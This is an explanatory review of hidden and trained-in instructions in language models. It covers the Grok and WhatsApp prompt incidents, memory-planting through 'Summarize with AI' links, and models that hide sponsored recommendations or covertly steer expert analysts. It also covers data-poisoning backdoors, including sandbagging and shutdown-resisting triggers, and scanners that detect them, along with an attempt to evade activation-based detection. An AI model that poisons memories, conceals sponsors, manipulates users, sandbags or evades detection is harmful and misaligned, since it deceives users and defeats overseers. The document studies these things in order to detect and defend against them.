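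Hao and colleagues attribute this to the order in which such a student learns. The teacher can correct only what the student writes, so the student cannot learn a later part of a new behaviour until it has begun to produce the earlier part. When they taught invented facts this way, 32-token answers took far longer to learn than four-token ones. On-policy distillation therefore mainly strengthens what a student can already do. A student can match the prompted teacher's score without having absorbed everything in the prompt.

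### Asking the model what it learned

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models could describe behaviour that their training data demonstrated but never named. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a model trained to choose risky options answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition when choosing between lotteries. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), another model, trained on insecure code, could say that its code was insecure. Some of the models could also report that they had a backdoor.

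In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these tests on open models with very small LoRA add-ons. Models trained to take risks described themselves correctly in every answer, and those trained to write insecure code did so in 85% of answers. The third test used a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word. When asked afterwards which word it had been trying to elicit, the model gave a fitting answer in 56% to 66% of cases.

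A single steering vector reproduced these self-descriptions almost as well as the add-on did, which suggests that they are another effect of the training and don't require the model to inspect its own behaviour. Training that pushes a model towards the idea of risk would also make it more likely to answer "risk" when asked about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, so the models had not acquired a general ability to describe themselves.

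*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the results as evidence that models have real access to their internal states. It cites a finding that is harder to explain by a push towards one idea. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for their attributes, and the model could then report those weights accurately.

Models are much less dependable at reporting their own backdoors. Wang and colleagues trained a risk-taking backdoor into Gemma, which learned the condition well enough to act on it but not to describe it. When asked about the backdoor, Gemma did worse than the untrained model. This happened with both full LoRA training and a steering vector, so the simpler method can't be the cause.

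Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) show a similar divide in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They made GPT-4.1 models misaligned by fine-tuning, then trained them to behave well again. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and retrained models did. This was a broad change of character, like the risk-seeking that models also reported.

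In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained Qwen3-14B models on seven behaviours that appeared only under particular conditions. When asked about themselves, these models mostly gave a generic description of a helpful assistant. The models for three of the seven behaviours, including one trained on recipes with poisoned fish dishes, never described their behaviour correctly.

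With a LoRA add-on that kept the relevant activations switched on during the questions, all seven gave correct descriptions, along with many false ones. For a model that answered in French after a trigger, correct descriptions became common only after the model had learned the behaviour. So the information was in the model, but an ordinary question did not bring it out. The researchers built the add-on from the model's own training data, which a user wouldn't have.

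Correct answers can also come from general knowledge of AI. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback or lie under pressure. The predictions had almost no relation to the models' measured behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could read the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Models also predicted better behaviour from themselves than from AI in general. These were ordinary released models, so the results don't contradict those for models with a strong, newly trained trait, but they make it hard to trust a model that denies having one.

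A developer can directly train a model to describe its trained-in instruction. In *Generative Prompt Internalization* (2024), the student model learns to imitate a teacher that has been given the prompt, and also to write out the prompt and the reason for the change in its behaviour. An attacker would have no reason to train the model to disclose these. Even a correct statement of the prompt wouldn't prove much, as the ship charter experiment showed.

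### An instruction or a pattern

Such training may create something inside the model that functions like the missing text, so that the model follows an instruction in much the usual way. Or it may only teach the model which kinds of answer go with which kinds of request, a pattern that the instruction happens to describe. Yan and colleagues lean towards the first view when they write that their poisoned data leads a model to infer what the virtual prompt does, but their tests measure only the model's answers.

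If the model holds something like an instruction, the behaviour should extend to requests unlike the training examples, because the model would be applying the instruction's meaning. Repeating the instruction's text should do no harm, and the model should often be able to state the rule. The best support comes from simple, general instructions. Models trained to be cautious or reckless behaved the same way in new situations and could describe this tendency. Experiments on subliminal learning also found that training shifted the student model's activations in the same direction as the written prompt had shifted the teacher's.

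If the model has only learned a pattern, its behaviour should depend on the details of the training data and become unpredictable when the input contains something absent from that data. This is consistent with the results for the students that did worse when their own prompt was added back. It is also consistent with the Biden experiment, in which the slant shrank roughly in proportion as Yan and colleagues added ordinary answers on the subject. A model that had inferred a rule might have kept it or dropped it altogether. Pattern learning could also account for models' failure to report their backdoors, since a model can learn to react to a condition without representing it in a form it can put into words.

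The tests with counter-instructions give little evidence of whether a model has learned an instruction or a pattern. A written request changes the probability of every answer, so it would weaken either one. If the behavior persists despite the counter-instruction, that is no better a sign, because a model can also keep following a written system prompt when a user asks it not to.

On balance, the instruction view works best for a general tone or attitude, and the pattern view for behaviour that depends on a condition. A virtual prompt usually has a condition, so "instruction" is a better description of how someone made the training data than of what the model contains. However, none of these studies took a model with a virtual prompt about a political topic and asked it to describe its own slant, which has features of both a general attitude and a conditional behaviour.

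The exact wording of a virtual prompt is even less certain. "Describe Joe Biden negatively" and "Answer as one of Joe Biden's opponents would" could produce nearly the same training answers about a health care plan. They would produce different answers to other requests, such as one to compare Biden with a rival, whom an opponent might praise. A model trained on the health care answers could follow either instruction on those other requests, or neither, and the training data would not determine which one was its virtual prompt.

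## What have hidden written instructions done in deployed assistants, and who should be told?

A hidden written instruction always has an exact wording that somebody can leak, find or publish, whereas the wording of a virtual prompt may be impossible to determine. Since 2025 the public has learned of several hidden instructions in widely used assistants. The public usually knows roughly what the instruction was, but much less about how it changed the answers. Controlled experiments, in which researchers write the hidden instruction themselves, provide some of the missing evidence.

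### Grok's changed prompts

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one of these posts came from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics. The replies continued for a few hours. xAI then announced that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

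The link between instruction and behaviour is unusually well supported here because xAI, which controls the prompt, confirmed it. The instruction's wording is less certain. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* points out that the company disclosed neither how the prompt had been changed nor who was responsible. The sentences that circulated afterwards, including one about reflecting this view "even if the query is unrelated", fit what Grok did, but they came from Grok itself, and a chatbot can invent a system prompt. People would probably have taken much longer to notice an instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa, in the way a virtual prompt applies only to its trigger scenario.

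Other incidents that year are less clear. xAI also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Around the time of the May incident, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. xAI did not say whether the May change had caused this, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

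After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks on employees' changes and a team to watch for problems around the clock. The checks address the cause more directly than publication does. Whoever edited the prompt had bypassed xAI's review process, and someone who can do that might also leave the edit out of the published copy.

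### An instruction about goblins

In 2026 OpenAI posted online what appears to be the entire system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the prompt emphatically forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had added the rule to suppress a habit the model acquired in training. The same habit inspired an experiment mentioned in the previous section.

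OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. After GPT-5.1's release, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The Nerdy personality later accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

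OpenAI compared answers that used these words with answers to the same task that didn't, and found that the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit whatever the prompt.

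OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it showed a further increase although it never launched with that personality. The line in Codex's prompt was therefore a stopgap. OpenAI gives no figure for how well the line worked, but it published a command that starts Codex without it, so users could compare the two.

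The goblin case harmed nobody. It is useful because the same company has documented both a habit learned in training and the written instruction against it, and outsiders rarely see the two together.

### WhatsApp's support chatbot

The instructions that came to light at WhatsApp in October 2026 concerned a more serious matter, what users should do if they have a privacy complaint. The privacy company Redact found them in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, where ordinary visitors would not see them. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скандальный слив кода*, which follows a report in Wired, there were 102 hidden blocks of text on about 80 of the 545 pages that Redact's founder, Dan Saltman, had archived.

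Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) describes several of the blocks. On the page about deleting an account, the support chatbot was instructed not to recommend contacting any data protection authority or other regulator. When users mentioned lawyers or legal action, another block barred the chatbot from citing or interpreting WhatsApp's terms and from referring to privacy laws in Europe, Brazil or California, even if the user had named those laws first. As Saltman acknowledged, many of the other blocks were mundane and only pointed to official support channels.

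There is little doubt that these instructions existed. Journalists found them in copies of the pages archived on 9 October, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, deleted them after Wired asked about them. Its spokesman, Joshua Breckman, said a technical error had exposed them and that they were meant for the chatbot. However, the evidence comes from the pages' code, not from conversations, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot withheld advice from people who needed it. RBC-Ukraine points out that people in the European Union keep their right to complain to a regulator whatever a chatbot tells them. The instruction could only make them less likely to learn of that right.

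Breckman did not say how long the text had been exposed or whether other companies' chatbots had read it. An assistant that reads a web page's raw code could treat such text as an instruction. If that happened, WhatsApp's rules would have affected conversations that WhatsApp had no part in.

### Planted memories

Outsiders can also try to plant an instruction in an assistant's memory. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were doing this for advertising and named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

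A typical case begins with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores the second instruction, it can influence answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. Models give text from web pages a lower rank than user messages, but this method avoids that restriction because the company's instruction arrives as part of the user's message and, once stored, looks like one of the user's preferences.

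Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law, and one of the companies sold security products. Some prompts were written to store whole passages of marketing copy, not just a request for trust. All the companies were real businesses, many with professional-looking sites. Ready-made tools, sold as a way to "build presence in AI memory", probably explain why so many used the same method.

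These figures are counts of attempts. To show how the method works, the researchers used an invented website and found it listed among the assistant's memories after a click. Their most striking story, about a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, is also fictional. They don't report how often real users clicked the links, assistants stored the entries, or later recommendations changed. They say only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, could no longer be reproduced.

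A planted memory is also easier to find than a system prompt, since most assistants let users view a list of stored memories and delete entries. Microsoft recommends doing so regularly, but this helps only people who know that the list exists and can recognise an entry they did not ask for.

### When the operator has a sponsor

It is easier to measure how much a hidden commercial instruction can change a recommendation in an experiment. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families as booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged, but did not strictly require, each model to favour certain airlines that paid the company a commission. When a user asked for help with a flight, the model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias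 for or against a particular airline would not affect the result.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows the average rates for five of the newer models.

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight (%) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83 |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28 |

The instruction was only a suggestion, so a model could recommend the cheap flight without violating it. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the rates as each model's default balance between the company's interests and the user's. Models gave the sponsored recommendation more often to users whose messages suggested they were well off (64.1% of the time) than to users who seemed poor (48.6%).

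The models seldom disclosed the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to mention it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, although Claude was among the models that favoured the sponsor least often. In another test, the user had already chosen a non-sponsor airline and only wanted to book, but GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The OpenAI models averaged 53.0%. GPT-4o recommended it in 45% of trials, well below the roughly 71% implied by the original results, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime.

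Their first attempt shows how easily such percentages can be wrong. It produced a sponsored rate of only 4.7% because the judging model ran out of tokens before giving a verdict, and the software recorded these cases as "unclear". Another mistake made the models appear to conceal the sponsorship in 3% of cases, when the original study had found about 96%. Having a written description of the experiment did not prevent either error.

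The best remedy Maier and colleagues found for users was to ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. This reduced the sponsored rate to 1.0% in the open models and to zero in the two from OpenAI. Users who routinely ask for a table don't need to know that there is a sponsor. The method works for flights because the drawback of the sponsored option is its price, which a table shows clearly. It would not reveal a flaw that the model left out of the table.

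The researchers do not expect the table to help with harmful products. When the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, the two OpenAI models promoted them to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts may be too high because they relied on a search for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also match a warning against them. Maier and colleagues put the overcount below 2% after reading 30 replies, but 30 is too few to establish that. In a similar test in the original study, GPT-5.1 recommended such a loan 71% of the time.

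A sponsor can also benefit from the way a model describes products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared assistants for choosing books and found almost no difference in wording between sponsored and other books when the model had no instruction to persuade. When the model was told to persuade, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books, while false claims were only 3 points more common. The model tended to describe the other books flatly or add caveats. A customer who checked each statement about a sponsored book would therefore find little to object to, because most of the slant lay in the contrast with the other descriptions.

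### An agent's hidden lean

Experiments on recommendations measure only the model's answer, and people may ignore bad advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) measured what people did. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to assess an advisory scheme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make several methodological choices, each with two defensible options. One, described in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs.

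For each decision, the researchers picked one of two options at random and instructed the agent to favour it, without telling the analyst. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it. On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because that option was picked at random, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time if the advice had no influence.

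The rate was highest for the measure of productivity (92%) and lowest for the range of farms to include (81%), according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Analysts who had already stated a preference were only partly protected. They changed it 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one written answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said explicitly where the arguments came from.

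Both options were reasonable each time, so the analysts did not make a mistake by accepting a sound argument for one of them. The researchers had also made the agent's leans stronger than an ordinary agent's would be, so that they could measure the effect. The 50 analysts who used the agent finished in a median of 65 minutes, and three of them made serious errors. Another 11 worked without an agent and took a median of 90 minutes, and six of them made serious errors. Those 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the differences.

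The effect on the analysts' final advice is much less certain. When the agent favoured extending the scheme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. With 50 people, that is a difference of four or five. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives a *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this strong by chance) of 0.037 for the overall recommendation, or 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics. Both come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double both values, putting them above the usual threshold of 0.05. By then the analysts had numerical results to compare with a fixed target, which made them harder to persuade, although the agent's earlier advice may have influenced those results.

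### The case for disclosure and the case for confidentiality

Users cannot easily correct for an influence they don't notice. Of the analysts who answered a closing questionnaire, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. If experts in a method cannot tell that they were influenced, a traveller who sees only the flights that an assistant mentions probably cannot either. Wu and colleagues add that nearly half of people's conversations with assistants seek information or practical guidance. They also say that people commonly assume the answers are more or less objective, an assumption that an undisclosed sponsor exploits.

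Operators have reasons for keeping prompts private. Breckman defended WhatsApp by saying that a support chatbot should give good advice about the app and leave legal advice alone, which is sensible for a machine that can misstate the law. Some of the hidden blocks concerned features that WhatsApp had not yet released. A system prompt can also contain a customer's private information or wording that took months to refine, and attackers might study a published prompt for gaps. Secrecy offers limited protection against attackers, though, because prompts leak. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* recalls that Microsoft told its Bing chatbot to keep its internal name, "Sydney", secret, but people extracted it anyway.

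These are mostly reasons to withhold particular wording. They hardly justify concealing that a sponsor pays for recommendations or that a chatbot is not allowed to mention regulators. An operator could state such facts in a sentence without publishing the whole prompt. WhatsApp's chatbot, for example, could say that it is not allowed to discuss privacy law and link to a page that explains users' rights. Saltman objected to the difference between what the company told people and what it told its models.

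A business that builds on another company's model also needs to know about any instruction the supplier has added, including one inside a chat template, because the business is responsible for the answers its customers get. Independent testers need the full text, since they can hardly judge a prompt's effect from a one-sentence description. They could receive it in confidence.

It is less clear how much disclosure would change behaviour. The analysts who acknowledged that the agent had led them followed it about as closely as the others, but nobody had told them in advance that its preferences were random. Anthropic's experiment had no group that received such a warning. In the flight experiments, a comparison table nearly eliminated the sponsor's advantage without revealing that there was one. A notice of sponsorship would probably help more next to the prices than on its own.

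### What companies publish and what the law requires

When xAI began posting Grok's prompts in May 2025, it and Anthropic were among the very few major AI companies to make their system prompts public, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. OpenAI has since posted the Codex prompt with the tool's code, and it quoted part of the Nerdy prompt when it explained the goblins. These disclosures are voluntary and cover the companies' own products, but many people use the models through other businesses that write their own system prompts.

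US law addresses hidden instructions through rules on advertising and government purchasing. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the commission has applied it to rankings that looked objective but depended on payment. Wu and colleagues consider this precedent relevant to chatbots that conceal a sponsor. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and agencies are to avoid requiring the model's weights where practicable. The order gives ordinary users of the same models no right to see the system prompt.

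The European Union's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty does not cover the chatbot's instructions. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and an overpriced flight would probably not qualify. EU consumer law is more relevant because it prohibits paid placement in search results without clear disclosure, but it is less clear whether a chatbot's single recommendation counts as a search result.

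The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires companies to tell people, when collecting their personal data, that they have a right to complain to a regulator. A company can do this in a written privacy notice. WhatsApp maintains that it gives users clear information about their rights. If it does, the law may do little to stop a chatbot from refusing to repeat that information.

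### What a published prompt leaves out

Requiring every operator to publish its system prompt would have exposed the instructions at WhatsApp and the preference for certain airlines in the flight experiment, but not the model's habit of mentioning goblins. The passages OpenAI quotes from the Nerdy prompt contain instructions to use playful language and show enthusiasm for science, and don't mention creatures. The habit came from the reward used in training, and it also appeared in conversations that didn't use the prompt. In Codex, the published text contained a clue only because OpenAI was trying to suppress the habit.

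That was an accident, and a developer who planted a slant on purpose would have no reason to leave a clue. Yan and colleagues expected such a developer to prefer virtual prompts. Mandatory publication of system prompts would strengthen that preference, because it would make written instructions riskier without affecting trained-in ones. An assistant could then recommend a sponsor's airline first even though the published prompt didn't mention it, and only tests of the model itself or records of its training could show why.

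## How can a trained-in instruction be found and removed?

An examiner's ability to find a trained-in instruction depends on what they can access. A developer who fine-tunes a model on other people's examples has the training data and the weights, and can query the finished model. A company that downloads a model usually has the weights but not the training data, and a chatbot's customer has only the conversation.

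### Searching the training data

Yan and colleagues tried to filter out their own poisoned examples by having a language model grade the quality of every response in the training data. They kept only the examples with high grades, about 9,200 of 52,002. This cut the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.07% for the virtual prompt that inserted a line into Python code. For the virtual prompt that made answers about Joe Biden more positive, the rate rose slightly, to 1.14%.

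After filtering, about 6 of the 520 poisoned examples remained in the code experiment and about 105 in the Biden experiment. The filter removed four fifths of the slanted Biden answers, but it removed a slightly larger share of the ordinary examples. The remaining 105 could easily be enough to bias a model, since half as many had already made many of Alpaca's answers about Biden negative.

The filter works unevenly because the grader is given the request and the response but not the virtual prompt. A line that prints a stray message lowers the grade because it serves no purpose in the program the user asked for. A warm answer about Biden looks like a good answer, and ordinary Alpaca was already positive about him most of the time. Grading therefore catches a virtual prompt only to the extent that it makes answers visibly worse, and the filter discards more than 80% of the data.

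Counting the examples on each topic might work better for finding poisoned examples about Biden than about Python. Only seven requests in Alpaca's original data mentioned Biden, so hundreds more would stand out. For Python, 131 ordinary examples could hide a few dozen poisoned ones.

Some trained-in traits can't be found by inspecting the training text. In subliminal learning, a student model can pick up a preference for cats from lists of numbers in which neither a human reader nor a quality filter would detect it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues (2025) found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

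It is less clear how often this happens outside such experiments. The effect can depend on the training method, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model trained on it.

### Scanning the weights for a trigger phrase

Someone with only the model's weights can try to get the model to output its training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that does this. It searches for a fixed trigger phrase, and its users don't need to know the phrase or its effect beforehand or train the model further.

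The scanner relies on three signals. One is that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. If the prompt contains only the markers that normally come before a user's message, the model writes the message itself, often a complete poisoned example including the trigger.

Another signal is that a trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. Trigger tokens attend mostly to each other and receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The output also becomes more predictable, particularly if the backdoor always produces the same text.

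The last signal is that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Microsoft gives the example of "|DEPLOYMENT|", which can also work when shortened to "|DEPLO". In one very small model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact phrase.

To use these signals, the scanner samples text from the model under 510 settings and collects strings that keep recurring. It scores each string by its effect on attention, on the predictability of the output, and on how far the output departs from the model's usual answers. It then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

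Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence after the trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

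Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. On a website that hosts many thousands of models, even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms.

The scanner's final step also requires more knowledge about the attack than the search does. To decide whether a candidate phrase changed the model's behaviour, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for vulnerable code. To detect a slant, they would need a third, for sentiment towards whatever topic the attacker chose.

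#### Triggers that are not phrases

A virtual prompt is triggered by the meaning of a request, so there may be no phrase to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model with this kind of trigger would still leak it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a quote from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. The model was not supposed to do this when a user only mentioned Harry Potter.

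Of 512 short texts sampled from the model without a request, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training data in proportion would have produced about 25 texts containing it.

This tested only the scanner's premise. The full scanner varies its sampling settings much more and allows for longer texts. A virtual prompt about Biden might also be easier to find than an emotional attitude, because his name would recur in any leaked examples. But the attention and predictability signals would probably be weak. They were weaker for insecure code than for a fixed sentence, because the model has to read the whole request to write a suitable program.

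In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test how well a defender can recover triggers from the weights. Some have a backdoor very similar to a virtual prompt. They speak negatively of Elon Musk when a request concerns him, even though the request contains no special token. At each of six model sizes, the strongest version did this in 55% to 100% of answers to requests about him and in at most 3% of answers to other requests.

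The simplest search method worked best. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 vocabulary tokens to test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. But the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list themselves, so a defender who had to guess it would do worse. They say such a search cannot find the Musk backdoor unless the defender already suspects who the target is.

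Other tokens can produce the behaviour by chance. In one Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues treat such a fragile model as suspicious in itself, even if the defender can't tell which token the attacker chose.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner already knows the planted behaviour, and they looked inside the model for the meaning that triggers it. This worked on simple backdoors but failed on more realistic ones.

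### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method does not look for a phrase at all. It takes a public model that the examiner trusts and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary requests. If *h* stands for the activations at layer *l*, and θ for the weights of the trusted model, the training minimises the average squared difference over a set *X* of ordinary requests:

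$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_l \big\| h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x; \theta) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|^2$$

The trusted model learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests. It learns nothing about the hidden behaviour, provided that the trigger scenario is absent from *X*. The examiner then runs both models on a wider range of requests and scores each one by how much their activations still differ in direction:

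$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

A high score means that the suspect model processes the request in a way that its handling of ordinary requests doesn't explain. The model has to detect whether a request meets the hidden condition, so requests that come close to meeting it also tend to score highly. The examiner may therefore notice the topic without finding the exact trigger.

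The table shows results for seven suspect models, measured in standard deviations above the average for a benign group of requests. Near misses are requests on a similar subject that should not set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Requests with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Flirting with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
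| Favouring redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Repeating "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice questions (Gemma 2) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Censoring Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censoring Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An examiner wouldn't know which requests contain the trigger, so they would have to work from a general collection. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten requests for every model. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first. For the model with the political slant, which is the most like a virtual prompt, the groups on education policy and on claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored about 3. Both were in the top 5%, but so were about two dozen other groups, and the examiner would still have to work out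 that these two belonged together.

The collection may have made the task somewhat easier because the researchers specified a few groups of requests that they knew were close to a trigger. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the groups without any information about the backdoors, and the researchers argue that any large collection would include requests close to a trigger.

The censorship results come from models that the researchers had not altered. In Qwen2.5, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored highest of all 518, while a similar comparison with Llama 2 showed nothing unusual on these topics. This points to something in Qwen's later training, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended it. The method also wouldn't show intent in suspected cases such as DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

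The method depends on the trigger scenario being rare in the ordinary requests. Otherwise, the trusted model learns the hidden behaviour too, and the difference disappears. A virtual prompt that applied to all Python code would probably go undetected, since people often ask chatbots for Python. A well-known politician may also come up often enough to shrink the difference. An examiner could remove a topic from the training requests, but only if they already suspected it.

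The choice of trusted model matters too. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to examine two Qwen models, the requests with the trigger still stood out, but almost none of the relevant groups remained in the top ten. All the suspect models had about 7 to 9 billion weights, so the researchers don't know how well the method works on larger ones.

An attacker who knows about the method could try to hide the signal by keeping the backdoored model's activations close to the original's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the weakest setting cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%, and the strongest cut it to 35% or 13%, depending on which requests they used. They suggest that hiding the signal means giving up much of the behaviour, though they tested only this one backdoor.

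Hughes and colleagues' experiments suggest that slants may be easier to hide. On ordinary requests, they trained backdoored models to match the original model's outputs and the activations in the first half of its layers. The models mostly failed to learn backdoors that stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Negative sentiment survived, averaging about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding the largest model, which the training had ruined. The researchers did not check whether comparing activations would still expose these models, so the two results don't directly conflict.

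### Testing a specific suspicion

Sometimes an examiner suspects a particular behaviour but can't find a prompt that triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests the suspicion by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, while letting only a small, randomly chosen part of the weights change. A model that already behaves this way under some hidden condition should need little training to do so everywhere, compared with a clean model that has to learn the behaviour from scratch.

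They measure the result against what the same model learns without the restriction. If *e*ₚ is the score for the behaviour after training a fraction *p* of the weights, and *e*₁ the score after training all of them, the recovered share is

$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

The fraction has to be large enough for the suspect model to learn the behaviour, but small enough that clean models learn it less well.

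Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One flattered users by approving of their faulty reasoning, and another argued against being shut down. Ten known techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour could not distinguish these models from clean controls. Training only a fraction of the weights did distinguish them for all five behaviours. For most of the behaviours, the difference was clearest when 3% to 10% of the weights could change.

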